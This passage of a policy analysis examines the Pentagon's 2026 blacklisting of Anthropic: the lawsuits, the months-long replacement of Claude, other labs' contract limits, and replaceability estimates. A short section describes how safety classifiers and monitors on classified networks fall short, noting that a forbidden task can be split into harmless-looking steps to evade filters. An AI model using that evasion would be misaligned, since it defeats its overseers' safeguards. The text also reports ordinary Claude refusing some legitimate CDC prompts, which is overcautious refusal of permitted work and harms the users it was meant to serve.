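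The designation cost Anthropic far more than the loss of a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company puts its lost business at billions of dollars, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Some of that loss came from other defence contractors. Alexander Harstrick, a partner at the investment firm J2 Ventures, said in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* that ten of the firm's portfolio companies had backed away from Claude for defence work and were replacing it.

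These penalties matter for judging how replaceable a lab is, because competitors deciding whether to accept the Pentagon's terms could see what had happened to the company that refused. They were therefore willing to step in partly because of the government's threats, and they might be less eager to replace a lab that left military work without being punished.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco permanently blocked one designation and the related bans. According to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), she ruled mainly that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its views, and the Fifth Amendment by penalizing it without due process.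 *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin left the Pentagon free to replace Claude with another supplier's product and forbade only wider punishment of Anthropic.

Reuters reported at the time that the ruling had ended the standoff. Less than a month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, whether the department or its contractors were using it. Katsas accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make an important operation fail. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

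On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also says Hegseth failed to give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

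A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties supported the request, as Vincent reported for DefenseScoop on 21 October. They include Jake Sullivan and Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. The officials called the Pentagon's security reasoning a pretext and pointed out that Hegseth had announced the penalty on social media before his department had justified it. They added that only the D.C. Circuit can review designations under the 2018 law, so its decision applies to every defence contractor in the country.

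The court had not answered the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. A victory for Anthropic would not by itself bring Claude back, because neither lawsuit can force the Pentagon to use it. The rulings will mainly affect how much the next company risks by refusing.

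### How long it took to replace Claude

The Pentagon found a willing supplier within hours. OpenAI announced on the night of 27 February that it had agreed to put its models on classified networks, and xAI had reached its own agreement earlier that week. How closely their terms matched Anthropic's and how fast they could deliver are separate questions.

Getting the new models to do Claude's work took months. Engineers first have to install a model on servers with no internet connection, and security officials have to approve it. Developers then have to rewrite software they had tuned to Claude, because two models can respond differently to the same instruction. After that, they test the new version on real tasks and retrain its users. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products then used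 in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Some units announced the change sooner. Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps told Janes on 20 March that the corps would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System. But in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

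The best figure comes from Michael, who told reporters on 10 September, "I'd say about 90% has transitioned." He added that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Michael's dates can be combined with Stanley's to estimate how long each part of the switch took, counting from the ban on 27 February:

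| Stage | Time after the ban |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agrees to supply classified networks | Hours |
| Maven work moves to other models | Between about 7 weeks and 4½ months |
| About 90% of classified work has moved | 6½ months |
| All classified work has moved, if Michael's forecast held | 7 months |

The range for Maven is based on the assumptions that the switch could not have begun before mid-April and that "months ago" meant at least two months. The 180 days allowed for removing Claude ran out on 2 September, so the Pentagon was already late when Michael spoke, unless officials had granted exceptions. Michael did not say whether "90%" referred to users, systems or tasks. The remaining 10% could be a few obscure programs or some of the hardest to move off Claude.

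Reluctance, as well as engineering work, may have slowed the change. Circlo describes substantial resistance among military staff and contractors, and reports that several federal agencies delayed on purpose because they expected Anthropic and the government to reach a deal. If so, a determined buyer would need less than seven months.

### How well the replacements worked

Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He is not a neutral judge, because he led the negotiations with Anthropic and the Pentagon drew much of its case against the company from his memorandum.

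His comparison would be flawed even if he had no stake in the outcome, because the users were comparing new versions of ChatGPT with the Claude models they had before the switch. AI models improve so quickly that a lab's September release may beat a competitor's model from the previous winter even if the competitor is still ahead. To measure what the military lost, someone would have to compare the replacements with the Claude models that Anthropic would have supplied by September. No one has published such a test, and a general's preference for a faster program does not show that it gives better advice.

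Other officials were less satisfied with the Pentagon's AI. One told Vincent that with a personal Claude subscription at home, they could do in 20 minutes work that would take four hours on government systems. The model itself may account for little of the difference. The official complained that GenAI.mil could not connect to an email inbox, let users build AI agents, or let other software call the models. Claude would have had the same limits if the Pentagon had put it on the portal, so the remark is better evidence that the military deploys commercial AI badly than that it chose the wrong supplier.

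The change also gave the Pentagon several frontier models on its classified networks, so it can compare them and switch between them more easily. Michael said that depending on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, since its developer might fall behind. The next lab that objects to a use of its model will therefore have less influence than Anthropic did in February 2026.

### Departures with time to prepare

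In both cases the old supplier kept working while the Pentagon looked for new ones. Google stayed on Maven for nine months after announcing its departure. Anthropic was willing to supply Claude on its own terms and did not choose to leave. Its models stayed in use after the ban. American strikes on Iran began the day after Hegseth's announcement, and Pentagon officials said the military was using Claude in the war, according to *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026).

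If the military had suddenly lost Claude on 27 February, it would have started a war without the only frontier model on its classified networks, and by Stanley's estimate it would have needed more than a month before a substitute could begin to take over. Maven could still have displayed maps and recognised vehicles, because those functions do not depend on a large language model, but analysts would have had to do more of the reading and summarising themselves. Anthropic says, however, that it could not have switched Claude off, so even a lab that wanted to leave immediately might not have been able to cause such a gap.

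The Pentagon also had other suppliers to turn to both times. OpenAI, Google and xAI already had Pentagon contracts and models of similar quality. In 2018 even more companies could build software to recognise vehicles in drone video. So neither departure shows what would have happened if every leading lab had refused together.

The government could have tried to compel a company under the Defense Production Act, although a court might have stopped it. It could also have run open-weight models, including those that OpenAI released in August 2025, or paid smaller firms to adapt such models. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that defence start-ups were suddenly receiving calls from generals and investors after Anthropic's expulsion. These substitutes would probably have been months behind the frontier, a delay that matters most for cyber operations.

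In February hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees tried to organise a joint refusal, signing an open letter that urged their companies to join Anthropic in rejecting the same two uses. The letter warned that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within a day or so of the letter.

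## Do partnerships change how militaries use AI?

Other companies soon followed OpenAI. By May 2026 eight firms had agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals*. They were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX (which had taken over xAI) and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-weight models. With so many suppliers, no single one decides whether American forces have AI. But a partner might affect how soon those forces get it, how well it works, what they may do with it, and how much the military and its suppliers depend on each other.

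### Speed

Even if the public can already buy a model, the government has to vet its supplier before an officer can use it on secret data. The model also has to go through the kind of installation and testing that slowed the replacement of Claude. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get its Top Secret clearance, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in which Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations. A lab that already has a clearance can deliver its next model sooner than a newcomer can.

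The best evidence of what labs do to speed up military use of AI comes from more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, that The Intercept sued to obtain. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed in July 2025 to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". These prototypes became the basis of tools now on classified networks. A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers to work inside the military. They can go to combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in regions such as the Middle East.

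Nobody has measured how much time such help saves. According to the Brennan Center, military leaders credit Project Maven with greatly reducing the time it takes to find and strike targets, but Maven was doing this before it included a large language model. Even with several willing labs, the Pentagon needed about seven months to move its classified work off Claude.

The government can also speed up by dropping its own checks. *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that Hegseth's AI strategy gives officials wide power to waive requirements while retirements and job cuts leave fewer people able to use that power well. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, warns that this year's defence policy bill would weaken requirements to test whether a product does what its maker promised. Ukraine and Britain have also tried to buy military AI faster, according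 to SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm. A lab does not cause these changes by signing a contract, but if it helps deploy a model quickly while the government tests less, it bears more of the responsibility for finding faults.

### Quality

Commercial models can be too cautious for government work. In 2025 the ordinary version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government and its contractors to fix the problem. Anthropic also trained separate models for national-security customers, called Claude Gov, which the Pentagon began using in March 2025. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), these models are better at handling classified material, which ordinary Claude may refuse to work with.

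Under the 2025 contracts, the Pentagon could also give the labs test questions based on military tasks and brief them on missions and threats. The labs would in turn advise on AI strategy, join officials in simulated crises, and forecast the risks of future models. A lab that learns which mistakes matter most to an intelligence analyst can train its model to avoid them. This is hard for a company that sells the military an ordinary subscription.

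Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She said that the labs' forecasts so far rested on little evidence and stressed dangers that suit the companies, such as an arms race. The government could reduce this problem by also paying independent evaluators, but the cuts to its own staff and testing rules make that less likely.

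Defence officials quoted in Anthropic's brief called Claude "far and away the best" model, and Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" at the same meeting where he threatened the company. But no public test compares analysts' errors with and without a specially trained model. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help make autonomous weapons more reliable.

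To a commander, a model that declines a lawful order is faulty, but the lab may have trained it to decline. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause asking for "minimal refusal rates" in a version of OpenAI's contract. A separate document, which both parties signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the text with the clause was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the text was a draft and that the Pentagon removed the clause when the company objected. If so, OpenAI successfully defended one of its safeguards. Either way, the text is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused.

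### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic loosened the limits in its contract while it worked with the military. In November 2024, one of its employees said that its ban on malicious cyber operations still applied to government customers. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The earlier ban may never have covered authorised attacks on an enemy's networks, but the later terms clearly allowed them. During the talks over GenAI.mil, Anthropic offered to give up most of its remaining restrictions, but not the two bans at the centre of the later dispute.

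OpenAI accepted the "all lawful uses" principle and then listed limits within it. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) bars the military from using its AI to "independently direct" autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons. The clause therefore adds few restrictions beyond the Pentagon's own rules.

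A future defense secretary could relax those rules. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published language partly supports this, because it cites the directive by its January 2023 date. But the passage on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. Tillipman (2026), who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that nobody can judge how fixing the rules in this way would work without the full agreement.

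After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their agreement on 2 March to prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys from companies. Amodei had objected to such purchases, which let officials obtain records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Tillipman sees a possible loophole in another part of the amendment, which forbids the military only from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. An analyst looking for a foreign spy might collect a great deal about Americans and describe the collection as incidental.

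Google's terms are weaker, according to leaked language that The Information reported in April. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes both parties agreeing that the military "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Read literally, the last phrase could allow mass surveillance under human supervision. The contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and requires it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

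In a more reassuring public statement, quoted by 9to5Google, Google said it was "committed to the private and public sector consensus" against both uses without appropriate human oversight. A company can also restrict its work by turning down particular projects. Tom's Hardware reports that Google left a $100 million drone-swarm programme around the time it signed.

The least is known about xAI, which has published no contract language. Fortune (2026) reports that it agreed to "any lawful purpose" before Google did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff he assumed xAI would effectively tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want." This is weak evidence, because Altman is a rival and was defending his own deal at the time. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that after the May agreements, one Pentagon contractor,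 which it does not name, said its deal required human oversight in certain situations.

The table compares the terms for classified work. Anthropic's column describes its arrangements before the ban, and Google's relies on the leaked language.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | The company's usage policy | All lawful purposes | Any lawful purpose | Any lawful purpose |
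| Mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden | Deliberate surveillance forbidden | "Should not" happen without appropriate oversight | No published limit |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare forbidden | Forbidden where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" happen without appropriate oversight | No published limit |
| Technical safeguards | Training before delivery, no control afterwards | Filters that the company runs | Filters that the company adjusts on request | Unknown |
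| Staff with clearances | Yes, but without a view of how the military uses the model | Yes, including engineers inside the military | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who decides a disputed case | Unclear, and the company could not enforce its view | The government first, though OpenAI can block requests or leave | The government | Probably the government |

### Who decides a disputed case

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about how much say the company wanted in operational decisions. Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to phone for permission, in real time, to make an exception to either ban. Anthropic denies asking for any part in operational decisions, and Lin found no evidence in the record that it had sought to restrict them beyond its usage policy. Nobody could run an air defence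 system that depended on such calls, but a written exception agreed in advance would make them unnecessary.

A company that thinks the military has broken its contract has few quick remedies. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and can seek money later. Many of the AI deals seem to be "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form that the Pentagon uses for prototypes. Tillipman explains that the standard dispute procedures do not apply to these agreements, so a supplier has only the rights it negotiated. The government also buys AI as an ordinary commercial product or through a contractor such as Palantir, and Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) describes how the supplier's rights differ with each route. When a contractor puts the model into its own platform, a separate agreement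 between the two firms may govern how the military uses it.

OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms. By then the forbidden use would already have happened, and the company might not be able to leave. The *Washington Post*, cited by Tillipman, reported that the administration was ready to use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was available.

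### What a company can see on a classified network

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed Claude, Anthropic could not read prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. So the two bans depended on the military's willingness to obey them. Anthropic could influence the model's behaviour only through training, before delivery, and the government then ran its own tests.

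Anthropic's inability to interfere also undermined the Pentagon's claim that the company might sabotage Claude during an operation. In court, Anthropic had to stress how little control it had, which helped its legal case but weakened the idea that its contract protected anyone.

OpenAI designed its arrangement to give it more control. Its models run only in the cloud, behind what it calls a safety stack. This includes classifiers, programs that can flag or block requests or answers that look forbidden. OpenAI keeps the right to update the classifiers, and says that researchers with security clearances will help check that the military respects its limits. It argues that other labs had removed technical safeguards and relied on usage policies, which describes Claude Gov fairly well.

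Even a good classifier detects only part of what is happening. Suppose an analyst asks a model to list every address where a certain phone was overnight. This request could help rescue a hostage, plan a strike abroad or track an American journalist, and the text may not reveal which. Someone could also divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps. Staff who work beside the analysts would know more about the purpose, but secrecy rules would stop them from telling the public and probably most of their colleagues.

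OpenAI puts too much weight on cloud deployment when it argues that its models cannot power autonomous weapons. A drone with a working radio link can still use a model in a data centre, and a cloud model could choose targets before the drone takes off. OpenAI has to rely on its filters and contract to prevent these uses.

OpenAI's filters may conflict with its contract, because the military could argue that blocking a lawful use breaks the company's promise to permit all lawful uses. In a January memorandum, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman told employees he hoped that having the best models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". By that reasoning, the safeguards will last only as long as the models are good enough for the government to tolerate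 them. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the February contract amendment, so outsiders cannot check who makes the final decision about what gets blocked.

### Venezuela and Iran

Two military operations in early 2026 give some idea of what these limits meant in practice. On 3 January American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir's software. Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has publicly confirmed this, and no public account explains what Claude did. It could have summarised documents or helped plan the assault.

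Press reports also linked the raid to a complaint that the Pentagon later used against Anthropic. An administration official said the company had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, but Anthropic denied asking. The court record confirms a narrower version. Michael declared that an Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The record doesn't identify the operation or show whether the executive was worried about morality, law or Claude's reliability. It does establish that Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

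The evidence about Iran is firmer. The American military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Pentagon officials have also acknowledged using Claude during the war. The more specific claims come from newspapers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for purposes including "target identification". The *Washington Post* reported that Claude, running inside Maven, was generating proposed targets.

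On the first day of the war, an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in that strike, he said he did not know. Without access to the prompts, he could hardly have known unless the Pentagon told him. No public evidence shows whether Claude selected the school.

Neither operation appears to have broken Anthropic's rules, even if every newspaper report is right, because the two bans did not cover software that proposes targets to an officer. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, the bans had not held back the military's adoption of Claude. So the disputed limits had little or no effect on how American forces fought in early 2026. They might have mattered later, as autonomous weapons improved or if a government wanted to watch its own citizens.

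The rule that a human makes the final decision doesn't specify how carefully that person must check. The Pentagon's figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours amounts to about one every three minutes. Many officers can work at once, and the military may have studied some targets for years, so this is not the time anyone spent on each one. But none of the published contract terms sets a minimum time for review or requires an officer to look at the evidence behind a recommendation. Either requirement would have applied to the military's reported use of Claude.

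### How the military and its suppliers come to need each other

By early 2026 Claude was hard for the Pentagon to give up because it was the only frontier model on classified networks. The military has since reduced its dependence on any one lab. When Google signed a deal, Cameron Stanley, the military's AI chief, said that avoiding reliance on a single supplier was a priority. DW lists Reflection, which develops open-weight models, among the new suppliers. With an open-weight model, the military gets a copy that the developer cannot take back.

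The Pentagon can replace an AI model more easily than the platform it runs on. When it replaced Claude inside Maven, it kept Palantir's software. Replacing that too would mean moving data and retraining staff across the armed forces. Hegseth's requirement that outsiders be able to replace parts of new systems could help if the department enforces it. Until then, the company that owns the platform has more lasting influence than the lab that supplies one of its models.

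The Pentagon has seen its choice of suppliers shrink before. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) describes a 1993 dinner, later called the "Last Supper", at which Pentagon officials warned about two dozen executives from leading defence contractors that there would not be enough work for everyone. A wave of mergers followed, and a 2022 Pentagon report found that 51 major aerospace and defence contractors had become five. Eight AI suppliers may offer more competition than that, but several of them also invest in one another or sell one another chips or cloud computing. Google and Amazon, for example, each owned more than 10% of Anthropic in April 2026, according to Anthropic's court brief.

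The military can also come to depend on its suppliers' judgement. If labs forecast the risks, advise on strategy and train the users, officials may lose the ability to tell when a lab is wrong.

The Pentagon matters to AI labs more for its effect on other customers than for its direct payments, as Anthropic found when defence contractors dropped Claude. Amodei says the company had already given up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, so it could afford to lose the Pentagon's own money. Direct contracts matter much more to Palantir, whose business grew around government work.

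The government can use this power to shape AI outside the military. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's terms can become unofficial rules for the whole industry. The agency that buys for civilian departments has already proposed a similar "any lawful" clause, which would prohibit AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's policies. The Pentagon has also begun to set terms for model outputs. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reports that in October the Pentagon issued guidance on buying AI that fits President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

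A lab with an unusually capable model keeps some bargaining power even after a ban, though probably only until a competitor offers something similar. In April 2026, weeks after the Pentagon called Anthropic a security risk, news outlets reported that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, had begun using the company's Mythos model. Amodei and White House officials were discussing further cooperation at about the same time.

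### The dispute over who should set limits

Supporters of partnership say a lab can protect people better by working with the military. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab, and the department planned a working group in which labs and officials would discuss privacy and new capabilities. The March amendment is the best evidence for this view, because the Pentagon accepted a clearer limit on domestic surveillance from a company it was working with. But Tillipman attributes the change to public backlash, including the open letter from Google and OpenAI employees and a consumer boycott. Anthropic's resistance had first drawn attention to the issue. OpenAI could negotiate the wording only because it was a partner, but it might never have asked for the change without outside pressure.

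Critics think partnerships speed up military AI and make it more acceptable without restraining it. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies big data and military conflict at Cambridge University, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the labs' stated limits. She said the contracts showed engineers working "in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing. The documents support her account of close cooperation but do not establish that any company has broken its own rules.

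The critics' claim about acceptability is harder to test. Close to 600 Google employees signed a letter against the company's classified deal in 2026, compared with about 4,000 against Maven in 2018, and this time management went ahead. This is consistent with military work having become normal inside the company, but employees may also have been more afraid of losing their jobs or more worried about China and Russia.

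The Pentagon argues that elected leaders, not companies, should decide how the country fights. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" if Anthropic remained a supplier, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Much of this argument is undisputed. Amodei accepts that the department makes military decisions, and Altman told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions". Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and a company that can set red lines could use them to block a policy that most citizens support.

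However, an elected government includes a legislature, and Congress has not passed rules for the uses in dispute. Tillipman argues that contracts are a poor substitute for law because officials negotiate them in private and can change them quickly, and because they bind only the companies that sign. When the Pentagon decides what is lawful and redacts the section on oversight, voters cannot see which limits their leaders have chosen. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* makes a case for using contracts to turn governments' legal duties into technical requirements before a company builds the system. For example, the Pentagon could require a log of who approved each target and what evidence they saw. If it wanted that requirement, it could impose it without Congress or a cooperative lab.

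The military could also build its own models. Suppliers could then no longer change the terms, and officers could train a model on secret data without sharing it with a company. But this would be expensive and slow. Israel's Unit 8200 was still training its Arabic model two years after ChatGPT appeared. Adapting an open-weight model from a firm such as Reflection would be cheaper, though the model may be some months behind the frontier. Either approach would remove the supplier's filters, its engineers and its right to end the contract. Those are weak protections, but little besides the military's own lawyers and inspectors would replace them until Congress or the courts set firmer limits.

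## How can the difference made by one lab be estimated?

The difference one lab makes is the gap between what the military has with the lab's help and what it would have without it. Nobody can observe both, so any estimate combines a few measurements with many guesses. Writing the guesses down at least makes clear which matter most. For example, the Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, but that measurement alone is not enough to estimate how much difference Anthropic's departure made.

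### Why replacement is usually partial

Much of the thinking about this problem comes from career advice. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone slightly less able, who would save nine. By taking the job, Sophie therefore saves one extra life a week, not ten. MacAskill applies the same subtraction to controversial work, such as engineering for a petrochemical company.

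80,000 Hours promoted this argument in its early years and later apologised for presenting it too simply. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that an employer may find no suitable substitute, and that the best candidate is often much better than the next. The person who would have taken the job also does something else instead, with effects that are hard to trace. Similarly, a lab that takes over Pentagon work has to find engineers and computing power for it, perhaps by taking them from its civilian products, while the lab that leaves can use its own for other work.

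Economics gives a way to calculate how much of a withdrawn supply others will replace. When a supplier leaves a market, the price rises, which attracts other suppliers and puts off some buyers. The result depends on two elasticities, which measure how strongly each group responds to price. If the elasticity of a product's supply is 2, for example, a 1% rise in price leads suppliers to offer 2% more. Writing *Eₛ* for the elasticity of supply and *E_d* for that of demand, each unit withdrawn reduces the total by about

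*E_d* / (*Eₛ* + *E_d*).

If supply and demand are equally elastic, other suppliers replace half of what one supplier withdraws. They replace all of it only if buyers ignore the price, or if other suppliers can expand without limit at the same cost. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, uses the same ratio to argue against the assumption that someone else will always fill the gap. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours commented on the post that one more applicant in an ordinary job market creates between 0.2 and 0.8 extra jobs, but he cited no data. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* warns that these elasticities vary widely and that researchers have seldom measured them for single industries.

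Fuel markets provide some better evidence. The US Bureau of Land Management approved four coal leases in Wyoming that would extend the lives of two mines, which produced about a fifth of America's coal. It did so on the assumption that other mines would supply just as much coal if it refused. In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that assumption as arbitrary. The bureau had itself said that the replacement coal would cost more, and higher coal prices make other sources of electricity more attractive. E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal* quotes the judges calling the assumption "irrational". The judges reviewed the bureau's reasoning but did not measure how much coal other mines would have supplied.

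Prest, Fell and colleagues, in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, estimated that leaving a barrel of oil in the ground avoids 40 to 50% of the emissions it would have caused, after accounting for other producers' responses. Emissions fell in nearly 99% of their 1.53 million simulations.

Replacement is probably more complete for AI than for oil. An oil company needs another well to produce more, but a lab can serve another customer by adding servers. The Pentagon also cares much less about the price of AI than a power company cares about the price of coal. If, to use invented figures, *E_d* is 0.2 and *E_s* is 2, the total falls by only 9% of what the lab withdrew. The military would have almost as much AI as before, so the effect of a lab's departure would depend mainly on how long the switch takes, how good the replacement is and what limits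 come with it.

The arms trade is a closer comparison in those respects, because an air force cannot easily replace one country's fighters with another's. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) examines what Pakistan and Turkey did when the United States cut off their weapons supply. Pakistan bought more from China, but during the Cold War China could offer mostly small arms and other simple equipment. Pakistan later made concessions to Washington to keep its American F-16s flying.

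A buyer that struggles to replace a supplier at first may need it much less in the long run. When the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme for buying Russian air defences, Turkey asked for more F-16s rather than quickly turning to Russian jets, because it had built its maintenance and logistics around the F-16. But an earlier American embargo, from 1975 to 1978, had prompted Turkey to develop its own arms industry, and the share of its equipment that came from abroad eventually fell from 70% to 30%.

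### Months of capability lost

A simple formula can combine the length of a switch with the quality of the replacement. Suppose a lab leaves at the start of a period of *T* months. The switch takes *t* months, during which the military keeps a share *c* of the service. After that it has a replacement worth a share *q* of what the original lab would have supplied. The loss, in months of the original service, is

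*t*(1 − *c*) + (*T* − *t*)(1 − *q*).

If the military takes seven months of a 24-month period to switch to a replacement and keeps 60% of the service during the switch, it loses 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 months of service. If the replacement is 95% as good, it loses another 17 × 0.05 = 0.85 months over the remaining 17 months. The total is 3.65 months, or about 15% of the two years. The seven-month switch is realistic, since the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October 2026, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The other values are only illustrations.

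Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Situation | *t* | *c* | *q* | Months lost | Share of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 7 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 3.65 | 15% |
| Old model keeps running during the switch | 7 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 4% |
| No near-equal rival | 7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 7.9 | 33% |
| Rival models already installed | 2 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 3% |
| Old model keeps running, and the replacement is better | 7 | 1 | 1.05 | −0.85 | −4% |

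Claude's removal most resembled the cases in which the old model keeps running, because the military kept using Claude after the ban. The value of *c* was probably a little below 1, since staff spent time on the switch and may have missed updates. The loss also depends on *q*, which nobody has measured. If the replacements were better than the models Anthropic would have supplied by then, the military gained from the switch.

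Over two years, the quality of the replacement matters more than a smooth switch. In the basic example, raising *q* by 0.1 saves the military 1.7 months, while raising *c* by 0.1 saves 0.7. With the other values unchanged, the loss is 25% of one year but 9% of five years, so the choice of period, *T*, can make the same departure look important or trivial. A short period is easier to defend for AI, because nobody can say which lab will be ahead in five years.

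The averages also hide differences between tasks. *q* is close to 1 for travel forms but could be far lower for cyber attacks until a competitor catches up, which took about five months in the case of Claude Mythos Preview. The formula also weights every month equally, although a commander would much rather lose a month of service in peacetime than during a war.

Once a military has several models installed, it loses much less when the next lab leaves. In the table, the loss falls from 3.65 months to 0.64. The Pentagon has already put several labs' models on its classified networks. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes designing military systems so that the model is easy to replace, which would shorten the switch further.

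### When several labs might refuse

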